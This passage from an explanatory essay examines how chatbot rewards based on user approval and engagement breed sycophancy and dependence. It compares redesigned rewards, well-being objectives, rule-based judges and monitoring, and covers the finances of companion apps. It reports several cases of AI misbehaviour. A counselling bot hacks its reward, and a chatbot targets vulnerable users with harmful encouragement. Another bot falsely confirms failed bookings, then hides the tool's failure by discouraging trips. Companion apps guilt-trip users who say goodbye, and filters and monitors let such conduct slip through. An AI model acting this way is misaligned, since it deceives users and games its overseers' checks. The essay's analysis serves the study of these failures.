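maximise R₀, subject to Rⱼ ≥ bⱼ for each other objective j

In the invented example from the section on GPT-4o, the careful reply scored 8 on the primary signal and the flattering reply scored 6. If every reply must score at least 7 on that signal, the flattering reply is ruled out, no matter how much users like it.

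In constrained reinforcement learning, the threshold usually applies to the average score. An algorithm enforces it by raising the weight on a score that is too low and lowering the weight on one that is high enough. Suppose a chatbot gives 98% of users the careful reply and flatters the 2% who reward flattery most. Its average primary score is 7.96, above the threshold of 7. The targeting that Williams and colleagues found would pass such a constraint, so to prevent it a company would need to apply the threshold to each reply or to each group of users.

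A ceiling on the reward stops training before the reward becomes misleading. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version based on work by Moskovitz and colleagues. Developers first train models to maximise the reward without a limit and score the results with a better measure of quality. They note the reward at which quality stops rising, repeat this several times, and use the lowest value as the limit. Meta's ceiling on win rates was a cruder attempt to do the same.

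This procedure needs the better measure that the company lacked, but only occasionally, not for every reply. A survey of a few thousand users could help set a ceiling on a thumbs-up reward, even if the company couldn't survey everyone after every conversation. The company would have to recheck the ceiling when the model or its users changed.

Developers can also add penalties as they discover problems. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling chatbot trained on a reward model built from clinical psychologists' preferences. Expert preferences didn't prevent reward hacking. The chatbot's reward kept rising, but its score on a benchmark of mental health conversations fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.39, and by the end about 60% of its replies began with "Okay".

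In their alternative, a second language model read a sample of replies every five training steps, looking for bad habits that the reward model seemed to reward. It described each habit, and a judge model took half a point off the reward of any reply that showed it. With these penalties, the benchmark score was 3.84 at the end of training. Training the chatbot in longer conversations with a simulated user didn't prevent reward hacking, but the penalties helped there too.

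These penalties resemble rule-based checks, but the preference score still determines most of the reward. They also work only if the second model detects the habit. Repeated use of "okay" is easy to detect in a sample of 32 replies, but harmful encouragement that only 2% of users receive could easily be absent from the sample.

### Training for well-being

With all of these methods, the company still decides what counts as a good result. In *Position*, the 2026 paper on well-being mentioned earlier, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues argue that companies should offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to turn it on, and the ordinary assistant could stay as it is for coding or summarising.

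They propose three principles for the company. It should change the objective to reward later outcomes, such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. It should let users choose the chatbot's role. It should also avoid paternalism by stating what the mode is for, having the chatbot justify its disagreements, and letting users overrule it.

Applying these principles means deciding what time horizon to use, which interests count and what role the assistant should play. The time horizon matters, for example, when someone keeps asking what another person's ambiguous romantic signals mean. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A reward that scores each reply separately never penalises this, because each reply seems fine.

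These interests include those of people outside the chat. When a user describes a quarrel with a friend, the friend cannot rate the chatbot's reply. Anderson and colleagues suggest constraints against harming others or undermining shared facts, and checks on whether the chatbot challenges some groups of users more than others.

Users could choose whether the chatbot acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. Their choice would show how much disagreement they want, so the chatbot wouldn't have to infer it from ratings. The widower might need a fourth role, since none of these is simply to provide company.

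Anderson and colleagues describe three training signals, at increasing cost:

- Scores for single replies could reward behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty or consider another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to show that these behaviours lead to better outcomes. A model could also learn to add "how might she see it?" to every reply without helping anyone see it.
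- A value model could predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, which would provide a reward at every step. The chatbot could learn to exploit its errors, as with any other reward model.
- People could compare whole courses of conversation after they know the results, preferring those that led to less regret. This is closest to user benefit but requires someone to collect outcomes over weeks or months.

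The paper proposes what to build and measure, but it reports no experiment in which a model trained this way improved anyone's life. The evidence from shopping and document writing supports only parts of the proposal.

### Can a company measure well-being well enough?

Well-being changes slowly, and much of what affects it has nothing to do with chatbots. If a user is happier in the spring, the reason may be a new relationship. Han and colleagues found that even retention, which a company can count automatically, can be difficult to predict from individual replies, and a life satisfaction score would be even harder to predict.

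Anderson and colleagues reply that companies already train on easier measures that may affect people's lives, without checking those effects. They suggest using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers have validated them. Standard questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale already exist. Starting with evaluation seems sensible, because noise is much less of a problem when comparing two large groups than when deciding which of two replies was better. A company could survey a sample of users, learn which short-term signals predict their answers, and train on those signals. Because of Goodhart's law, it would need to repeat the survey after each major update.

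The surveys also raise privacy problems, because finding out whether relationship advice worked requires asking users what happened in the relationship. Anderson and colleagues want this data collection to be voluntary and minimal, which protects users but makes the sample less representative.

Chatbots can also game surveys. A chatbot could learn to cheer people up just before the questionnaire, or to persuade them that their conversations had changed their lives. It could also raise the average by driving unhappy people away. Suppose 60 users rate their lives 8 out of 10 and 40 rate theirs 3, for an average of 6. If half of the unhappy group stop using the chatbot and don't answer, the average among the remaining 80 is 6.75, though nobody's life has improved.

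The company can make the survey harder to game by including everyone it assigned to a version, even those who left, and by sending the questionnaire separately from the chatbot. It can ask about events, such as how often someone saw friends, as well as feelings. It can also keep some measures out of training, so that it has a warning if the trained measure rises and the others don't. A chatbot could still game a survey with all these precautions, but that would be considerably harder than winning a thumbs-up.

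### Who decides what is good for a user?

A company that trains a chatbot to improve people's lives needs some idea of what a better life is. It might decide that users should drink less, spend more time with friends or think twice before quitting their jobs. Many people would disagree with at least one of these goals, and most didn't ask the company how they should live. The chatbot could also push users towards these goals without their noticing.

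In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) support training AI to help people flourish, but they take this objection seriously. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which someone authorises a system to help them act on their own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which others define or enforce those goals. Someone who wants to stop drinking could ask a chatbot to challenge their excuses, while someone who wants wine recommendations should be able to get them without a lecture. People who prefer an assistant that just follows instructions should be able to choose one.

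Another way to limit paternalism is to help people think without steering them towards an answer. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes AI that does this by asking questions to support open-ended inquiry. Questions can also steer people, though. Asking the clerk whether she can afford to quit can lead her to a different conclusion than asking whether she can bear to stay.

The objection that this is paternalistic also applies to the rewards companies use now. Training on thumbs-ups favours what users like at the moment, and training on return visits favours habits. Neither is neutral about what is good for people, and users rarely get to choose between them. A company that discloses what it is optimising for and lets people turn it off would in that respect be less paternalistic than one that optimises for engagement without telling anyone.

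User consent leaves some problems unsolved. Anderson and colleagues admit that default settings and labels can still steer people, and they want auditors to examine them. A person may also choose coaching one day and demand flattery a few days later, and it isn't obvious which choice the chatbot should respect. Anderson and colleagues would always let users overrule the chatbot or switch modes, though it may first point out a worrying pattern, such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance. This protects autonomy, but it also lets the people most attached to flattery keep getting it. People who never turn on the well-being mode will keep using the default assistant, which is trained on whatever the company already rewards.

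## Rule-based checks, and how they compare with reward design

A company can also keep its reward and write down what the chatbot must not do. A rule such as "Don't pressure a user who says goodbye" requires much less agreement about how people should live than "improve users' well-being", and anyone can test it by reading a reply. In a rule-based check, code, a classifier, a judge model or a person compares a model's behaviour with a written criterion like this one. Meta's counts of emoji and stock phrases were the simplest kind of check.

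### Where a written rule can act

A developer could apply the rule about goodbyes at several points.

During training, a judge model could score each reply against the rule, or against a set of criteria called a rubric, and the developer could add that score to the reward. Anthropic does something close to this with its constitution. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the document's principles to critique and revise its own replies during training. If a draft farewell made the user feel guilty, the model would notice this and write a plainer one, and Anthropic could train it on the new version. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company also uses the document to create synthetic data and rank responses. The rankings express the rule as preferences, which a reward model can learn in the same way it learns a human contractor's.

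The developer could instead use the rule as a filter, deleting examples that break it before the model trains on them. This leaves the reward unchanged, so training still reinforces whatever users rate highly among the remaining examples.

Before a release, the company could send the finished model a few hundred goodbyes and block the launch if too many replies broke the rule. (OpenAI had no launch test of this kind for sycophancy in April 2025.) After the release, a monitor could apply the same rule to a sample of real conversations.

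A break reminder is cruder. The app suggests stopping after a set time, such as an hour. Nobody has to judge the conversation, and the model's training doesn't affect whether the reminder appears, which may be why some laws now require reminders in companion products. But a timer would interrupt the widower from the previous section in the middle of a story about his wife, just as it would someone who had meant to be asleep two hours earlier.

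Rubrics and filters change what the model learns, while launch tests and monitors give the company information that helps users only if the company acts on it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model should also not tell people what it predicts they want to hear.

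*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising any model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point out the consequences and help the user think them through, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will later think as a decision they have already made. This comes close to making user benefit the goal, while leaving the decision to the user.

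OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The commitment depends heavily on the word "non-beneficial", because somebody has to decide which time benefited the user. It also concerns how OpenAI trains its models, and testing replies cannot show outsiders what the reward contained.

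Most of the Spec consists of defaults, which apply unless a user or developer asks for something else. OpenAI lists avoiding sycophancy among them, so a company building a companion product on its models could probably ask for a more flattering character within the firm safety limits. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI wants a default personality that is warm "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user", according to a blog post from its staff, *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*.

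In Anthropic's constitution, Askell and colleagues write that Claude should avoid flattering people or encouraging excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. They compare the right kind of engagement to friendship, in which people come back because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. The document covers Anthropic's general models, but some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

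The two companies differ in how much they rely on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to teach good judgement, although they acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. They worry that a rigid rule can teach a model unintended lessons. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help the person, may learn that protecting itself matters more than meeting the person's needs.

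Neither company claims that its models always follow these documents. One reason OpenAI gives is that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study that tested models against their developers' rules, cites the sycophantic GPT-4o update as an example of the gap between rules and behaviour.

### Turning rules into tests

Testing a rule requires inventing situations in which a model might break it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for the whole Model Spec. OpenAI identified 225 important clauses and used models such as GPT-5 to help write 596 short conversations that test them. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the model passes only if it does so when the user asks for three to choose from.

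A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and a short rubric for that case, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is at least 6.

| Model | Share of replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

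GPT-4o did worst, though part of the gap exists because OpenAI changed some rules after training it. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, since every prompt counts equally, however rare or important the situation. A score of 87% therefore doesn't mean that 13% of real conversations break the rules.

The suite also averages fewer than three prompts per clause, too few to reliably catch occasional violations. A model that broke a rule one time in ten would pass three prompts in a row 73% of the time. OpenAI has more detailed tests for particular problems, including sycophancy, but the prompts in this suite are short, simple exchanges, so they can't show how a model treats someone who has been confiding in it for months.

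Academic benchmarks go into more detail on companionship and retention. *DarkBench* (2025) tests for six "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people against their own interests. Its "user retention" category covers replies that try to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. It does not measure whether people come back. Another category covers chatbots that present themselves as people, and the sycophancy category covers even slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's existing views.

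These definitions are fairly easy to apply to a single reply. But a chatbot could reinforce someone's views without dishonesty by mentioning only the true facts that support them, and the sycophancy definition seems to miss this.

For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) wrote 368 prompts covering 31 behaviours that occur when people grow attached to a chatbot. They classified each reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary, or neutral. Replies that reinforced companionship were much more common in all four models they tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4), although the models differed markedly.

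A high rate of such replies isn't necessarily bad. A kind answer to the widower might count as reinforcing companionship, and Kaffee and colleagues think that both emotional support and boundaries matter for well-being. The benchmark is more useful for describing how models differ than for setting a pass mark.

*Beyond Small Talk* (October 2026) applied INTIMA's measures with three judge models instead of one. Whenever a simulated user disclosed something personal, each judge rated the model's reply as low, medium or high on ten behaviours, including sycophancy, isolation and retention. The three judges each gave a different rating in only about 1.57% of cases. This is limited evidence that the ratings are reliable, because two judges choosing "low" and one choosing "high" counted as a majority, and all three can make the same mistake. The judges also saw only one message and its reply at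 a time, so a change over the conversation could appear only if researchers compared the ratings from turn to turn.

### Checking real conversations

With monitoring, developers don't have to guess what users will write. Anthropic runs prepared tests for sycophancy and for conversations about suicide and self-harm, but it has also measured sycophancy in real use. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description of a classifier that checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly.

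The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The overall average alone would have hidden these differences, which suggest where to look first. The rates also depend on how the classifier treats hard cases. If someone describes a religious experience that nobody can verify, for example, it isn't obvious how much Claude should push back.

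Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that the findings informed the training of two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and that sycophancy in relationship guidance fell by half. This shows how a monitor can lead to improvement. The evidence would be stronger if people who asked for the advice also judged it better months later.

### Adding checks to a bad reward

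These results don't show how well checks work when training keeps rewarding the behaviour they are meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues tested this by adding safeguards to their experiment with simulated users, in which a chatbot had learned to encourage harmful behaviour to win approval.

The researchers first added ordinary safety training. They took examples from two public collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU SafeRLHF, in which people had picked the better of two replies. They split each comparison into one good example and one bad example, and mixed these into every round of training.

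Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, although they improved the chatbot's benchmark scores. Anyone relying on those scores would have thought the safeguard had worked. The likely reason is that the safety data was more like the benchmark questions than like a conversation with a dependent user who wants permission to relapse.

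Next, they used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to filter the training conversations. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour and discard those conversations
- a longer set of principles, similar to a constitution
- a harm score from 1 to 5, discarding any conversation that scored above 2
- the general instruction again, but using the flagged conversations as examples of what not to do

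The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly the best. Flagged conversations can be used as bad examples instead of being thrown away, which pushes the chatbot away from them. Combining the use of bad examples with the finer harm score did not give the benefits of both.

The booking task had the most worrying result. The filter stopped the chatbot from learning to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel. Users still didn't find out that the booking tool had failed.

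Discouraging a trip may harm an individual user less than a false confirmation, which could leave a family standing outside a full restaurant. But it is harder to detect, because a user who stays home may never learn that the chatbot had an incentive to discourage the trip, while a false booking is discovered when someone tries to use it.

The researchers had expected the filter to work here because they had shown the judge the failed booking attempt, told it that the user couldn't see the attempt, and listed hiding an error as an example of deception in its instructions.

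In therapy talk and political questions, by contrast, the judge was good at recognising harm, and the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output. But the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully, even when trained only on borderline examples that the judge considered acceptable. A better judge might therefore solve only part of the problem. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a small model, and a current model would probably recognise more of the subtle steering in the booking task. But users would still give the highest ratings to whichever remaining replies indulged them most.

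A reward based on the task's result would have dealt with the booking problem more directly. If the chatbot had earned points only for making a real reservation or honestly reporting the error, it would have earned nothing for a false confirmation or a discouraging remark. The therapy conversations have no result as easy to verify.

These experiments have the same limits as the original ones, including simulated users and mostly a small model from 2024. One clear case is enough to show that benchmark scores can improve while harm continues, so the experiments are good evidence of that, but they are weaker evidence of how often filters would fail in a commercial system.

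### How many conversations a company has to read

A check can also fail because nobody examines the right conversation. Suppose 2% of conversations contain harmful encouragement, and a reviewer reads a random sample of 50. If each conversation has a 98% chance of being harmless, the chance that the sample contains no harmful ones is:

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

So the reviewer would miss the problem entirely more than a third of the time. More generally, if a share p of conversations is affected and the judge recognises a share s of those, the chance of detecting nothing in a sample of n is:

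(1 − p × s)^n

The table gives the sample a company would need for a 95% chance of detecting at least one case.

| Share of conversations affected | Share of cases the judge recognises | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 149 |
| 2% | Half | 299 |
| 0.2% | All | 1,497 |
| 0.2% | Half | 2,995 |

The lower rate may be more realistic for the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If 2% of users are vulnerable, and only one in ten of their conversations touches on the vulnerability, the harm appears in 0.2% of conversations.

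A language model can judge 3,000 conversations cheaply, but false alarms add to the cost. Suppose the judge also flags 5% of harmless conversations. In a sample of 299 conversations with a 2% rate of harm, it would catch about three of the six harmful ones and wrongly flag about 15 others. Someone would have to read all 18 to find the three real cases. If the company applied this judge to a million conversations a day, it would get about 59,000 flags a day, of which about 49,000 would be wrong.

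Detecting one case is also a low standard, because it shows that a problem exists but not whether a new version is worse than the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with an ordinary significance test, a company would need about 2,300 conversations from each version, even with a perfect judge. With the imperfect judge above, it would need about 41,000, because false alarms would obscure most of the difference.

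Repeated testing weakens a launch test further. Suppose a company will release a model if it finds no harm in 50 conversations. A version that causes harm in 2% of conversations passes 36% of the time. If the company makes small changes that don't affect the problem and tests again, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 74%. This can happen without anyone intending it if the company investigates failures more carefully than passes.

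A company checking for sycophancy can read far fewer conversations if it samples from topics where sycophancy is common. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that about 6% of the Claude conversations Anthropic analysed were requests for personal guidance. If 9% of those contained sycophancy and no other conversations did, a company sampling at random would need to read about 550 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding a case. It would need to read 11 if it sampled only relationship conversations, where the rate was 25%.

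Rule-based checks work only if the company knows where to look. In one follow-up experiment by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot targeted users who liked red, a trait reviewers would be unlikely to check first. A company can partly address this by giving the model the same message with many different user profiles and looking for large differences in the advice. Someone would still have to judge whether those differences are appropriate, since a doctor and a frightened patient should get different answers to the same question.

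The problem is harder for outside auditors. Williams and colleagues point out that to judge a model on conversations like those it trained on, an auditor needs access to those conversations, which usually only the developer has.

### The two approaches on the same failures

The table compares a written rule with the redesigned rewards from the previous section.

| Failure | Written rule | Redesigned reward | Cost | Likely false alarms |
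|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | Detects it well in a single reply | Discourages it if people give ratings after the consequences | Low for the rule; the reward needs real or simulated outcomes | Praise for work that deserves it |
| Guilt at goodbye | Detects it very well, since the moment and the act are both visible | Discourages it only if the outcome measure includes regret about staying | A few dozen test goodbyes per character; later surveys for the reward | A jealous character in a story the user chose |
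| Slow growth of dependence | Mostly misses it in single replies; a time limit detects heavy use only | Could discourage it with outcomes over months | Following the same people for months, including those who leave | Content heavy users, and people going through a bad month |
| Harm confined to a few users | Detects it with a large or well-chosen sample | May leave it in place if the reward is an average | Thousands of judged conversations, or outcome data for each group | Many, because real cases are rare |
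| Omission | Misses it unless the judge knows what the reply should have included | Discourages it if the user later learns what was missing | Expert knowledge for the rule; outcome data for the reward | Short answers that left out something unimportant |

Making users feel guilty for saying goodbye is the clearest case for a rule. De Freitas and colleagues found five companion apps that responded manipulatively to some goodbyes, with the lowest rate at 13.5%. At that rate, a tester would need only 21 goodbyes for a 95% chance of seeing manipulation. User ratings would be a less reliable guide, since people hardly minded when an app promised "one more thing". A company can prohibit that tactic even if users don't object to it.

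The same case shows where the rule needs judgement. Someone writing a melodrama with a chatbot may want the abandoned lover to beg. A strict rule would spoil the scene, while an exception for fiction would cover most of what happens on a role-play app. The company could apply the rule only when the user has clearly left the story, for example by typing that they have to go to work. That would settle many cases, but not all.

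A user can become dependent on a chatbot even if no single reply is wrong. Suppose someone asks a companion chatbot for comfort every evening for three months and gets a kind, honest answer each time. A judge could approve all ninety replies while she gradually stopped calling her sister. A monitor could flag ninety consecutive evenings of use, but it would also flag someone practising Spanish every evening. To tell the two users apart, the company would have to know something about their lives outside the app. A well-being survey would help, whether the company used it as a check or as part of the reward.

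Both approaches have trouble dealing with harm to a few users because both tend to use averages. A benchmark gives one score for all prompts, and a reward adds up the results for all users. A minimum standard for each group protects only the groups the company has thought to define. The company might also have to record which users are lonely, ill or easily led. That information would help it protect them, but would be dangerous in a system that still rewarded engagement.

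Both rules and later ratings can miss omissions. When the accounts clerk asks about quitting, a chatbot can leave out her savings without breaking a rule against lying. A rule that every reply must mention relevant risks would catch the omission, but it would also encourage long lists of warnings, which Askell and colleagues count as a fault. A later rating would work better for the clerk, because she would notice when her money ran out. It would not help the person whom the chatbot had talked out of a booking. Like the people who bought nothing in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, that person would never learn what they had missed.

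### What each approach does well

Rules work best when people can describe the bad act in advance and recognise it when it happens. Different judges can then reach similar verdicts, and the company can explain them to a user or a regulator. A single violation can be enough to justify action. For example, a company doesn't need to wait months to decide whether a chatbot should threaten suicide when its user tries to leave.

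Rule-based checks work badly when a behaviour is harmful only in excess or in context. A worried person may need reassurance on Monday, for example, but by Friday it may be keeping them from seeing a doctor. A rulebook could specify how many times to reassure someone about each kind of symptom, but it would be enormous and still wrong for many people.

A reward can influence behaviour that nobody has described. CollabLLM had no list of when to ask about a user's needs, but it learned to ask because its questions led to better results later. Rewards are risky for the same reason, since a model can also learn harmful habits that nobody has described. OpenAI acknowledges that explicit rules won't cover everything that matters, such as keeping track of what a person intends over time. It still wants written rules because people can debate and revise them.

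Many of the two companies' published principles fall between these cases. A judge with enough knowledge of the subject can assess flattery from a reply. But whether someone's reliance on Claude is in their "genuine interest", or whether an hour on ChatGPT was "non-beneficial", depends on facts that aren't in the conversation. A judge model given those phrases would produce a score, but the score would often be a guess.

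### When a rule becomes a reward

A company that has written a good rule will be tempted to train on it. The rule then becomes part of the model's training objective instead of a separate check, so the judge's mistakes matter much more.

In an invented example, a fifth of a chatbot's candidate replies are flattering. A judge model catches 90% of those, but also wrongly rejects 10% of the honest replies. If the company picks one reply at random from those that pass, the chance that it is flattering is only 2.7%, so the judge works well as a filter for random replies.

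Now suppose the company uses best-of-N selection. It generates 16 replies, removes those that fail the check, and keeps the one with the highest predicted user rating. Suppose also that users always prefer flattery. Each candidate has a 2% chance of being flattering and passing the check anyway, so the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28

The company would train on a flattering reply 28% of the time, ten times as often as when it chose at random. With 64 candidates, it would do so 73% of the time. The judge is as accurate as before, but the selection now favours replies it has misjudged. The check is still worth having, because without it the company would choose a flattering reply 97% of the time with only 16 candidates.

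Putting the judge's score directly into the reward creates the same pressure. Under a rule that a chatbot should encourage other relationships, for example, the model might learn to end every reply with a suggestion to call a friend, a habit as empty as the "Okay" that opened so many replies from Baldo and colleagues' counselling chatbot. The user would soon stop reading the suggestion, but a judge checking for encouragement would keep giving it credit.

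Companies can still train on some written rules. A rule against claiming to be human, for example, is easy to judge correctly, so the judge makes few mistakes that training could reinforce. The danger is greater when criteria are vague or when a rule conflicts with a strong reward for approval or engagement. In the case of a conflict, reducing the reward for approval or engagement may help more than improving the judge.

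A company can also keep some checks out of training. It could train with one judge and test with another, preferably a different model with differently worded criteria, and have people read a sample of the conversations on which the two disagree. Not training on the test results takes some discipline, because they will keep including examples that look like ideal training data. Once the company trains on them, it needs new tests.

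## What companion and entertainment companies gain and lose

A company that knows how to correct a harmful chatbot can still lose money by doing so. How much it loses depends on where its revenue comes from, since only some kinds of revenue grow with every message.

### What an extra message is worth

The following formula gives the monthly profit from one user:

Profit = F + (a − c) × m

Here F is the monthly fee, a is the advertising income per message, c is the computing cost per message, and m is the number of messages. For example, suppose the fee is $10 and each message costs $0.002 to compute.

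| Messages in a month | Profit without advertising | Profit with advertising at $0.003 per message |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $8 | $11 |
| 3,000 | $4 | $13 |
| 6,000 | −$2 | $16 |

Without advertising, the company loses money on anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages. With advertising, each message brings in a tenth of a cent more than it costs, so the heaviest users become the most profitable. Selling messages individually has the same effect whenever the price is higher than the computing cost.

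A company that charges a flat subscription has a reason to keep conversations short while keeping the subscriber paying. People mostly renew apps they still use, so the company gains more from return visits than from long conversations.

Subscriptions can also reward attachment. Suppose a company charges $10 a month and spends $2 on computing for every 1,000 messages. It earns $4 a month from a user who sends 3,000 messages. If she has an 80% chance of renewing each month, she stays for five months on average, and the company earns $20 in total. Now suppose a chatbot designed to encourage attachment raises her messages to 4,000 a month and her chance of renewing to 90%. The company earns only $2 a month, but she stays for ten months on average, so the total is still $20. If computing costs then fall by half, the company earns $35 from her with the original chatbot and $60 with the one that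 encourages attachment. Cheaper computing therefore makes it more profitable to keep people attached.

Character.AI's finances are far from either column of the table. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, describes a sworn declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams. The app had about 12 million monthly users, and active users spent an average of about two hours a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising but was losing $8–9 million a month.

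According to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August, or about $7 million a month. Advertising revenue in August covered about a third of that monthly average. Some of the computing was probably for training rather than replies, but on average an extra message seems to have cost the company more than it earned in advertising.

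A chatbot company can raise revenue by showing more advertisements or lower costs by using cheaper models, and Character.AI did both. Neither requires a more addictive chatbot, but both can make the product worse. 404 Media's *Lobotomized Character AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* reports that the company replaced several models that users liked, and that one user found the new model generic and less willing to take part in dialogue.

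Engagement can also raise a company's valuation before it produces a profit, if investors treat it as a sign of future revenue. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. Customers also pay for companionship. PYMNTS reports that mobile revenue from companion apps grew more than twelvefold in three years, to $150 million in the first quarter of 2026.

### OpenAI's aims and its targets

In its August 2025 statement, OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure of success but counted return visits. It also argued that its goals match its users', because people who get real help will subscribe "for the long haul". That argument fits a flat subscription, where the company earns money from renewals but extra messages only add to its costs.

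Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that he told staff the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

In December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to pause side projects and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He wrote that this should put OpenAI at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. According to Schechner and colleagues, he also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and mirror a person's tone.

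These goals don't directly contradict the August statement, in which OpenAI openly counted return visits as evidence that ChatGPT was useful, but the October memo made those visits a target. Either better answers or a chatbot that people find harder to leave alone could bring in 5% more daily users, and the reporting doesn't establish which changes OpenAI made to reach the goal. The company also said that in October it had cut by 65% the rate of replies that fell short of its mental health guidance, so it was working on safety and growth at the same time.

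OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that the advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. They help fund a free version, and more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. By October, over 100,000 advertisers were using the system, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

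EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue reached $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. This holiday increase may not last. Even at the higher rate, ads bring in at most 25 cents a month per weekly user, far less than a subscriber pays, but they may be the only revenue from users who never subscribe.

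Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes a system that infers what a user wants over several turns and then runs an ad auction. A short conversation about which accounting software to buy is probably worth more to advertisers than a three-hour conversation about a breakup. Companies may therefore have more incentive to encourage shopping than to prolong conversations in general, although a longer conversation gives the system more information about the user.

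EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that one system chooses ChatGPT's advertisements and another writes its replies. This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to influence an answer directly, but managers could still prefer a version of ChatGPT that earned more from advertising in an A/B test. To rule that out, OpenAI would also have to keep advertising revenue out of its release decisions.

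ChatGPT has also taken on some features of a companion. In October 2025 OpenAI announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults, and by February 2026 users could choose a "friendly" style and adjust its warmth and enthusiasm. However, OpenAI staff have written that they don't want the default personality to seek emotional bonds. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a September poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

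### Correcting a chatbot that people love

After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o protest and found that some users grieved for the old model much as people grieve for a dead friend, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. One user told OpenAI's Sam Altman that such strong bonds were "a measure of success".

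Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, which gave anyone attached to it a reason to pay. He also said OpenAI would consider its usage when deciding how long to keep it. OpenAI eventually set its retirement for 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. More people may have missed the model, since free users had already lost access.

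As the date approached, supporters of GPT-4o sent thousands of messages during a live interview with Altman, and some tried to build their own copies of the model. OpenAI had tried to accommodate them by making its newer models warmer, but supporters disliked the new safeguards, including those that discouraged the relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

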